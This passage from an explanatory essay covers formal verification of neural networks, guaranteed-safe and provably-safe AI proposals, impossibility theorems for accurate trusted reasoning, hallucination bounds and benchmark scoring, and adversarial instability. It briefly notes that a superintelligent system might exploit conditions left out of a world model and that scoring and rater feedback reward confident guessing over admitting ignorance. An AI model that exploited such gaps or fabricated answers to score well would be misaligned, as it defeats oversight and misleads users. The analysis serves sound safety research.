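Rounding also affects how the competition judges answers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one verifier could prove a property while another gave a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and rejected any that violated the input limits, even slightly. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still be judged differently in another environment.

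Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply a proof with each positive answer, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network covers only numbers, so even a flawless one doesn't guarantee how a physical system will behave. For example, the proof for the drone controller in the table replaces the real drone with a second small network that researchers trained to imitate how a drone moves. If the imitation is inaccurate, the real drone may become unstable even though the proof is correct.

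Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make this dependence explicit. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

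The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

For example, suppose a delivery drone must not hit stationary obstacles. According to the world model, the drone flies at up to 10 metres per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds, slows by at least 5 metres per second every second, and measures distances to within 1 metre. It therefore travels at most 2 metres before braking and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. If a sensor reading of 14 metres triggers braking, the obstacle is at least 13 metres away, so the drone stops at least 1 metre short of it.

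If a strong tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second every second, the drone needs 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres to stop and may hit the obstacle. This can happen even though the original calculation was correct, because the world model overestimated the braking.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model has to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where possible. For example, an engineer who is unsure about the wind could assume the drone slows by only 3 metres per second each second and make it react at 20 metres. The guarantee would then still hold in the tailwind, but the drone would stop more often than it needs to.

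*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People don't have to understand the system, because they can require it to prove that each action it recommends is safe. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check it step by step. The bank could therefore accept a proof from an AI it doesn't trust.

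Tegmark and Omohundro would place such checks wherever AI can affect the world. Chips would not run uncertified programs, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. But "provably impossible" always means impossible within a model. A superintelligent system can't refute a correct theorem about the drone, but it might find a condition that the engineers left out of their model, such as a tailwind.

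Critics doubt that the most important threats can be modeled adequately. Engineers formally verified part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain design errors but did not show that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the parachute, the weather and many other factors.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would have to cover what the sequence could do as part of a virus, or after someone inserted it into a human cell. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple bacterial cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that such modelling is far beyond the state of the art and that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unknown.

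"Harm" is also difficult to specify. A chatbot can mislead people with a genuine photograph presented out of context, so a rule against false statements would not be enough. Even harm confined to computers is hard to specify. A program that sends only ordinary requests to an online database could still trigger an unknown bug if it sends them in a particular sequence. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the flaws of every system the program might contact.

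Proponents reply that they want to design systems whose safety is provable, not to verify arbitrary ones. They add that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers have well-tested models based on those laws.

The argument from physics is weak because knowing the laws does not make the calculation feasible. Nobody can work out a virus's effect on a patient from the behaviour of its particles, for example. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements and approximations, so their guarantees depend on those too. However, a common objection to physical models is also too strong. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that the next revision of physics might make a safety proof irrelevant, but that depends on the revision. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but the difference is far too small to affect how a drone brakes.

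The argument from design is better because designers can sometimes avoid the difficult question. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could be designed to make only sequences on an approved list. Its manufacturer could prove, without a model of the human body, that the software never accepts any other sequence. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the machine would refuse many harmless new ones. Someone would also have to make sure that the machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof.

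In the FAR.AI talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling medicines. The comparison supports a weaker demand than proof, because regulators approve medicines mainly on the basis of trials, which give statistical evidence about side effects, and don't require proof that a drug can never harm anyone.

### Proofs written by AI systems

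Formal verification has long been slow and expensive. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer), announced a machine-checked proof of its correctness. The project took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, few companies can afford to verify their software.

AI could considerably reduce the work these proofs require. Language models often make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a bad attempt wastes time without producing a false guarantee. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4. *VeruSteer* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of choosing what to repair next when using Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs.

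People can also use AI to write the verifier. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors, 56 fewer problems than the winner. This is good evidence that Vibecheck is reliable, but tests don't prove that it is sound.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a way to apply such proofs to what a neural network has learned. He reports that an automated method examined a network trained to add numbers and produced a Python program that does the same. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the Python program, so users get the guarantee if they run that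 program instead of the network. If they keep the network, they also need a proof that its output always matches the program's.

When proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulties are the specification and the world model. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An omission in a specification of "harm" may be harder to spot.

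AI can help people draft specifications and look for gaps in them. It can also help build world models, although these still need measurements, such as how well a drone brakes in the wind. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what the users meant or that the world model matches how the drone behaves.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that AI-written verified software is welcome but is not a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only verified tools and gave up on generally capable AI would struggle to compete with those who didn't.

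## Never giving a false answer

A proof checker can reject a wrong proof, but most answers people want from AI systems don't come with a proof. Suppose the bank adds an assistant, built on a language model, to answer questions from staff and customers, and requires that it never give a false answer. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would meet this requirement. It is harder to meet it with an assistant that is also useful.

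### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of the following properties:

- It is accurate if it answers every question either correctly or not at all. If the system is random, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- It is trusted by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may have a proof, test results or no good reason at all.
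- It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Let A be a system that reads a program's code and outputs "halts", "doesn't halt" or "don't know". Assume for now that A always finishes and uses no randomness. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. G then runs forever if A outputs "halts" and stops at once otherwise.

1. If A output "halts", G would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never outputs "halts" for G.
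2. Since A outputs something else, G stops.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow these two steps, and so can prove that G halts.
4. A can never give that answer, so A is not human-level.

"Doesn't halt" would also be false, so A has to abstain. G closely resembles the program in Turing's proof about the halting problem, but that proof concerns algorithms that must always answer, while A may abstain.

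The full proof also covers systems that are random or sometimes never finish. It uses a program Q that reads another program P and a record T of A's working. If T is a valid record that ends with the answer "P always halts", Q runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise Q returns 0. If A is accurate, P halts in the first case, so Q always halts. Now suppose A could answer "Q always halts", so that some record of its working ends with that answer. Given its own code and that record, Q would have to produce an output equal to the same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

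The argument also works for other properties, such as harmlessness. If a program, like the model in the proof by Melo and colleagues, does harm only when A approves it, an accurate A has to withhold approval, so the program never does harm. The bank would lose very little by rejecting such a program.

Under this definition, a system that solved every problem people have ever solved except G would still be less than human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is worst-case and that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may come across self-referential questions in practice. An AI system that reviews software could well encounter code that calls the same AI system, but only code that acts against the system's verdict would cause this problem.

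People don't need any special insight to solve the problem either. Their proof that G halts depends on the assumption that A is accurate. A system that can write sentences could report "if I am accurate, G halts" without contradiction. Once A has abstained, anyone can also run G and watch it stop.

People can get into the same position. Someone who never says anything false can't truthfully answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", but if she stays silent, a bystander can see that the correct answer is no. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from the arguments of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that people can have mathematical insights that no machine can have. Developers could train a new version of A that solves G, but someone could then write a new G that defeats that version.

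The limits on halting disappear in principle for computers with finite memory, but Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version of their theorem that still applies. For any number of steps T, a program S can run A on the question of whether S halts within T steps. If A answers that it doesn't, S stops at once, and otherwise S runs forever. If A gave this answer early, S would stop before step T and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore has to abstain unless it runs for at least T − c steps, where c is the small, fixed number of steps that S needs besides running A. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that S does not halt within T steps, however large T is.

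If T is 10¹⁸ and A takes a billion steps per second, A needs more than 30 years to reach an answer that a person can prove in minutes. A can still reach it, because if A runs for longer than T steps, S can't stop in time to make the answer false.

There is also a version for systems that may sometimes be wrong. If A outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and the same applies to "doesn't halt". The counterexample is a program that runs A on its own code many times to estimate whether A outputs "halts" more than half the time. If so, it runs forever, and if not, it halts. The estimate is correct at least 99 per cent of the time unless p is exactly one half, and that case also violates the condition. If p is 0.8, for example, the program almost never halts, and if p is 0.3, it almost always does. A can meet the condition only by never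 outputting "halts", even though the program then halts with a probability of at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, but their definition would also allow it to output "doesn't halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

This condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages over many cases, as with the loan scores. Panigrahy and Sharan require the numbers to match for each program separately, so their theorem doesn't rule out a system that is calibrated on average.

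### The consistent reasoning paradox

People can usually recognise the same problem in different words. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) call this consistent reasoning in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They find collections of simple arithmetic problems that some AI can always solve correctly if each problem has a single fixed wording. But an AI that accepts every wording of these problems and always answers will give infinitely many false answers, even with unlimited memory and time.

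In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose is equally good. The difficulty arises when the problem's wording gives a program for calculating a rate to any desired precision instead of the rate itself.

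A simplified case shows how this leads to false answers. Let a₂ be 1/2, and let a₁ be 1/2 or slightly more or less. Someone who has the AI's code can describe a₁ by a program that outputs 0.5 as its approximation until the AI has chosen a treatment. The program then settles on a value slightly above or below 0.5, whichever makes the other treatment faster. The AI can request more digits before it chooses, but an AI that always answers must eventually choose.

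If the AI has to accept only one wording per problem, it can always answer correctly. It stores the one wording that describes equal rates. For any other wording, it can keep reading digits until they show which rate is higher, which they eventually will. This method fails if the AI has to accept every wording, because infinitely many wordings describe equal rates and no algorithm can recognise them all.

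The AI can avoid false answers if it is allowed to give up. It compares the rates for M minutes. If it finds a difference, it answers with a proof, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". This AI is never wrong, and it solves every problem with unequal rates if M is large enough. When the rates are equal, it always gives up, although any answer would have been correct.

Bastounis and colleagues describe such behaviour with an "I don't know" function. The function is 1 for questions that the AI answers if it has enough time, and 0 for questions that it never answers. In this example, no algorithm that always finishes can compute the function, so the AI can't always tell in advance whether it will ever answer a question. It has to try, and stop if it reaches a time limit. Bastounis and colleagues show that every AI that is either correct or abstains has such a function, and that its value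 can change only from 0 to 1 as the AI gets more time.

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that artificial general intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers, but their theorem shows only that no random checker can judge the AI's answers correctly with a probability above one half on every input. A checker could still be right about 99 per cent of the questions that people ask.

The questions the AI is guaranteed to fail contain its own program, plus at most 3,300 other characters if the program is written in MATLAB. A question needs only the part of the program that handles arithmetic, but in a neural network this may be hard to separate from the rest, and a question containing a whole large language model would run to billions or trillions of numbers. Bastounis and colleagues also report that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, two chatbots from 2024, solved one short version of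 the treatment problem and failed on another. This is evidence that those chatbots made arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't support the theorem, which guarantees failure only on much longer questions.

### Facts that appear only once

Most false answers from language models have a more ordinary cause. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

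Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To make the conditions as favourable as possible, they assume that every statement in the training text is true and that no document contains more than one. They consider only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They also assume that false statements of this kind greatly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training text makes some unseen statements more likely to be true than others.

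The derivation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much of the real text consists of facts that the model has never seen. Suppose the training text contains n facts. Remove one at random. The probability that it doesn't appear among the others is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once. This fraction is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next fact from the same source will be new. (Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.)
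2. Apply calibration. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements that it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. If 20 per cent of the facts in real text are new, a calibrated model has to generate unseen statements at least about 20 per cent of the time.
3. Count the errors. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. Nearly all the unseen statements it generates are therefore hallucinations.

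With a probability of at least 99 per cent, this gives the bound

hallucination rate ≥ (fraction of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n.

For example, if 200,000 of a million facts appear only once in the training data, and there are a billion false statements for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19.3 per cent of the statements it generates. The bound can't be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that repeats known facts most of the time, picks unseen statements at random otherwise, and hallucinates no more often than the fraction of facts seen once.

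This version of the bound is too weak to be useful for birthdays, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and 300/364 is already 0.82. Kalai and colleagues later proved a tighter version that covers answers to questions and allows for "I don't know". If 20 per cent of 100 million training examples name a person who appears only once, the tighter bound on a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 18 per cent.

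The theory also predicts where models have no statistical reason to hallucinate. Few titles of books and articles appear only once in the training data, so Kalai and Vempala infer that invented references must have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store that data. Models also needn't hallucinate about facts that follow from a learnable rule, such as which of two numbers is larger, even if the numbers weren't in the training data.

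Kalai and colleagues also derive a more general result that covers other kinds of error. Suppose someone uses a language model to classify a set of statements, half of them valid and half errors, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The researchers show that if the model is calibrated and possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements, it generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements in this test.

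A model can make errors because it is too simple to capture a pattern that exists. Older models called trigram models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If both sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong.

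Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, and developers change their models after pretraining. Calibration here means matching the frequencies in text, not being right 70 per cent of the time when claiming 70 per cent confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" whenever someone asks for an obscure birthday is badly calibrated, because ordinary text contains that reply far less often. But it isn't overconfident, and the bank would have no reason to object to it.

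### Scoring that rewards guessing

Hallucinations persist even though further training could remove them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

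They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only if the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and 9 points for t = 0.9.

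Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both of them can answer 60 questions with certainty and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model guesses, so it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. The other abstains on the 40 questions it can't answer. Their expected scores are:

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
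| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Guessing raises a model's score in the top two rows, where the threshold is below 25 per cent. The top row is how models are usually scored today, so the usual scoring ranks the model with 30 false answers above the one with none.

Researchers have penalised wrong answers before, but Kalai and colleagues want the test instructions to state the confidence threshold, because the best behaviour depends on it. An ideal model would answer more questions at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.9, and testers could check this by comparing its error rates at different thresholds. They also want to change the leading tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination, because otherwise a developer whose model abstains would gain on a few specialised tests and lose on all the well-known ones.

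The usual scoring certainly rewards guessing. How much this contributes to hallucinations is less clear, because Kalai and colleagues analyse scoring rules and don't report an experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucinations. After pretraining, developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can also reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance, even if tests stopped rewarding guesses.

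### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no change in training or testing can eliminate hallucinations. It defines a hallucination as any disagreement between a computable language model and a computable "ground truth" function, which gives the correct answer to every question. It proves that language models can't learn all computable functions, and concludes that a model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

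A standard argument of this kind lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines a function that gives the correct answers, chosen so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gives at least one wrong answer. But this function is defined specifically to contradict the models. The argument doesn't show that any model must be wrong about birthdays or interest rates, or how often it will be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues that hallucinations can still be rare.

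The definition also matters because it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination when the correct answer is, for example, a date. The bank requires that the assistant never state a falsehood, and Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that meets this requirement. The program has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions that are in the database, does well-formed sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never gives a false answer. This shows that false answers are inevitable only for a system that has to answer, though the program is far less useful than a modern language model.

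Some writers draw practical advice from the theorem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) suggests that, if the theorem is correct, developers should aim to manage and disclose hallucinations, not to eliminate them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers that models need external aids, such as document search and human intervention, because they can't correct themselves completely. Search often helps because it supplies facts that the model didn't learn, but the theorem is not a reason to use it. The theorem also applies to a language model combined with a search program, since the combination is still a program.

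In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue for a different limit, based on computational complexity. They argue that transformer language models can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether someone else has carried them out correctly, because a transformer does a limited amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces. If a model does 10¹² operations before its first word, and a task needs at least 10¹⁴, the model can't have completed the task by the time it produces that word.

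The limit applies to a model that has to answer immediately, but a model can write out intermediate steps, and each additional word adds computation. Kalai and colleagues give an example with a much easier task, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

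A model can also pass the task to an ordinary program. At a billion steps per second, 10¹⁴ steps take about 28 hours. Some tasks would take any computer too long, so neither tools nor more reasoning would help. But checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Factoring a very large number may be infeasible, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. When a task is out of reach, the model can still avoid giving a false answer by declining to answer.

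Tools don't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, the usual scoring still rewards guessing over abstaining. A search also can't help with mistakes such as miscounting letters. For the bank, the safest design is an assistant that copies figures such as interest rates directly from the bank's records and passes every other question to an employee. This guarantees correct figures if the records are correct and the program looks up the right entry.

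If the bank wants the assistant to answer open questions too, the assistant needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. There is some evidence that models can provide one. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites research from 2022 in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Open questions are harder, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways and an answer can be partly right. Confidence estimates that are too high can also let through many false answers. Suppose the bank sets a threshold of 0.9, but 30 per cent of the answers that the assistant rates at 95 per cent are false. Under the scoring rule, these answers lose an average of 2 points each (0.7 − 0.3 × 9).

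## Stable neural networks that exist but cannot be trained

Suppose the bank has specified that its loan program's score must be accurate and must barely change when an applicant's data change slightly. A mathematician can often prove that some neural network meets such a specification. According to the universal approximation theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. But the theorem doesn't give developers a method for finding the right network.

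Proving that something exists can be much easier than finding it. For example, if one program prints "true" and another prints "false", one of them correctly answers whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody knows which. A training method also has to work for a whole class of data sets. A suitable network may exist for each data set even though no single algorithm finds them all.

### A shortcut in the data

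In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis and colleagues construct problems of this kind. Each input has a position x₁ and a mark x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends only on the position. The label is 0 for positions between 1/2 and 1, then 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, then 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on, in ever narrower stripes. Inputs in the data can have only one position in each stripe, such as 2/3, 2/5, 2/7 and 2/9 in the first four.

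The mark provides a shortcut because, in every example, it is 0 if the label is 0 and a tiny number δ if the label is 1. A network that ignores the position and outputs x₂/δ gets every example right, and it needs only one neuron. But if δ is one millionth, lowering the mark by a millionth changes the network's output from 1 to 0, while the correct label is still 1. The bank would have a similar problem if its software had added a cent to the recorded income of every customer who repaid.

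A stable network has to follow the stripes, which takes many neurons. In a network with one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons, each neuron switches on or off at most once as the position varies. These switching points divide the line into at most N + 1 pieces. On each piece the output is a straight line, which crosses the threshold of 1/2 at most once, so the network can change its answer at most N + 1 times. If the labels change N + 2 times, the network must get at least one label wrong.

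For example, the positions 2/3, 2/5, 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and 2/13 have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which change five times. A network with three neurons can change its answer only four times. A fourth neuron might be enough for these six positions, but there are always more stripes. A deeper network whose hidden layers have N₁, N₂, … neurons can produce more pieces, up to (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…, but the number is still finite.

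### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns certain functions f that label inputs with two or more coordinates as 0 or 1. For each such function and every ε > 0, there are sources of data for which the following holds. Fix the network's dimensions, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Then draw r training examples and s test examples, with

r + s ≥ C · max(p⁻³, [q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)),

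where C is a fixed constant. With a probability above 1 − p:

- Some network φ with these dimensions labels every training and test example correctly.
- For every network with these dimensions, there is a change η, smaller than ε and affecting at most two coordinates, that makes the network err on at least q of the examples. Its output at x + η differs from the correct label f(x + η) by at least 1/2.
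- A network ψ with other dimensions gives the correct label at every point within (Cn)⁻⁴ of an example, where n is the larger of r and s, divided by p.

The instability affects every network with the fixed dimensions, however developers train it. Adversarial training, a common defence that trains the network on deliberately altered inputs, doesn't help. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that if it makes such a network more stable, it must also make the network less accurate. More data don't help either, and the network can even make mistakes on inputs very close to its training examples.

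The network ψ avoids the problem by growing with the data, since the proof gives it two neurons for every stripe the data might reach. It also ignores the mark, so changing the mark cannot change its output. Someone who knew that only the position mattered could build ψ directly, but that fact cannot be learned from the data, because the shortcut and the stripes give the same label for every example the source can produce.

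### Margins that shrink as the data grow

The radius (Cn)⁻⁴ within which ψ is certain to be right becomes 10,000 times smaller with ten times as much data. The fourth power comes from the width of the narrowest stripes in the data. High-numbered stripes are common enough in this source that n examples typically include stripes numbered as high as about n². Stripe k lies between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k, so its width is about 1/k², which is n⁻⁴ when k = n².

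The radius is also extremely small. The proof requires C to be at least about 4 million, and the theorem applies only with at least C examples, so the guaranteed radius is always below 10⁻⁵¹. Even without the constant, two million examples would give a radius of about 6 × 10⁻²⁶. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 0.4 are about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart, so an ordinary computer couldn't represent such small changes. The network ψ is stable in a mathematical sense, but that is little use to a bank that wants its score to withstand a one-dollar error however many loans it has on record.

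The argument would fail if the stripes had a minimum width. If each stripe were at least 0.01 wide, for example, at most 100 would fit between 0 and 1. A network could represent them with about 200 neurons, two for each change of label, no matter how much data there was. Inputs with many coordinates can have far more regions, and the geometric arguments about adversarial perturbations are more relevant to them.

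The assumption of fixed dimensions is realistic for a single training run, since developers usually choose a network's size beforehand. But the amount of data the theorem requires grows very quickly with the number of layers. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, it is more than 10⁵¹ examples, or more than 10⁴⁵ even if C were only 1, and no real data set is close to that size. Developers with more data also tend to train larger networks, which is the kind of change the theorem requires.

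Bastounis and colleagues prove their result for uncountably many functions, but this doesn't show that such problems are common, because all the functions have the same pattern of stripes, stretched by a factor between 1/2 and 1. The shortcut probably does carry over to real data, where a network can score well on every test by using a feature that matches the labels but that a tiny change can erase.

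### Best networks that no algorithm can find

The second result of Bastounis and colleagues concerns computation. Computers round most numbers, so they assume that a training algorithm can read each coordinate to any finite number of digits, but never exactly.

If δ is exactly 0 and there are enough examples, no network with the fixed dimensions can fit all the labels, but if δ is positive, however small, some network fits them perfectly. The best network's outputs are very different in the two cases, yet an algorithm that has read a million zeros in the digits of δ still cannot determine which case it is in.

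The theorem applies to any fixed dimensions and any randomised algorithm. In each case, there are training sets for which a best network exists, but the algorithm has at most a 1/2 chance of computing that network's outputs. The errors are large, up to nearly 1/4 when the labels are 0 and 1. The result holds even for idealised computers that do exact arithmetic on real numbers.

However, the algorithm fails only because it has to find the best network of a given size. A larger network that follows the stripes would fit the labels whether or not δ is 0, so an algorithm that can choose the size doesn't have to determine which is the case.

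Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, prove a related result about a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, suppose an algorithm has to choose a weight w between −1 and 1 to minimize the loss −t · w, where t depends on the data. The best weight is 1 if t is positive and −1 if t is negative. If t is too close to zero for the algorithm to determine its sign, the algorithm may choose the wrong weight, and even the compromise w = 0 is a distance of 1 from the best weight. The same kind of tie causes the difficulty in the consistent reasoning paradox.

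Lee and colleagues show that this happens in a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and nine adjustable weights. With 14 or more examples, no algorithm can guarantee for every data set that the weights it finds are less than 4 away from weights with the lowest possible loss. So developers cannot rely on any stopping rule to determine that the weights are close to the best ones.

But a network with poor weights can still perform well. In the simple example, if t is one millionth, the worst possible weight has a loss only two millionths higher than the best. Lee and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns the weights, not the function the network computes, and that the lowest loss can be computable even when the weights that achieve it are not. They recommend caution with methods that interpret or alter a trained network's weights directly. The bank cares mainly about the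 scores, so a network with a nearly minimal loss may serve it just as well.

### How many digits an algorithm can get right

Whether an algorithm can compute a suitable network may also depend on the accuracy required. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, study the reconstruction of an image x from measurements

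y = Ax + e,

where A describes how the scanner measures and e is noise. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners often take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, to save time, so many images fit the same measurements. Standard methods choose among them by solving an optimisation problem that favours images with a simple description.

Neural networks that solve these optimisation problems always exist. Yet for any whole numbers K > 2 and L, there are classes of problems for which all of the following hold:

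- No training algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network correct to K digits with a probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm can produce a network correct to K − 1 digits, but no such algorithm can keep within a limit on training data set in advance.
- Some algorithm can produce a network correct to K − 2 digits from at most L training examples.

For K = 3, a few examples are enough to get one correct digit, two digits may require an arbitrarily large amount of data, and three digits are impossible. As before, the algorithms receive only approximations of the numbers in A and y. By the standard measures, the problems are not unusually sensitive to small changes, so the usual checks would not reveal the difficulty.

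Colbrook and colleagues tested this with two kinds of network on constructed problems. In one test, both networks had errors of about 0.003, so they were correct to two digits but not three, as the theorem predicts.

How much this matters depends on K. If K is 10, an image correct to nine digits is more than good enough for a doctor, but if K is 3, the error in the third digit could be visible. The theorem doesn't establish what K is for real MRI scans, or whether they belong to one of these classes.

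### FIRENET

Stability and accuracy also conflict in image reconstruction. Suppose two images differ by 10 units, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. Any method that reconstructs both images accurately must turn a change of 0.01 in the measurements into a change of 10 in the image, so it is unstable. A method can be both accurate and stable only if the images it has to handle include no such pairs.

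*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* gives conditions that rule out such pairs, and an algorithm that then builds a stable and accurate network. The researchers call these networks FIRENETs, for "fast iterative restarted networks". There are two main conditions:

- The images must be sparse in wavelets. Wavelets are small patterns at different scales, and an image is sparse if it is nearly a combination of only a few of them at each scale. Most natural images meet this condition approximately.
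- The measurements must distinguish clearly between sparse images. The researchers prove that suitable random sampling patterns achieve this with high probability for the kind of measurements used in MRI.

A FIRENET's layers carry out the steps of an optimisation method, which restarts at intervals to converge faster. The network's error is at most the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the noise in the measurements, the second is proportional to how far the image is from being sparse, and the third shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Doubling the number of layers reduces the third term from 0.01 to about 0.0001. The bound holds for any noise of a given size, including noise that an attacker chooses.

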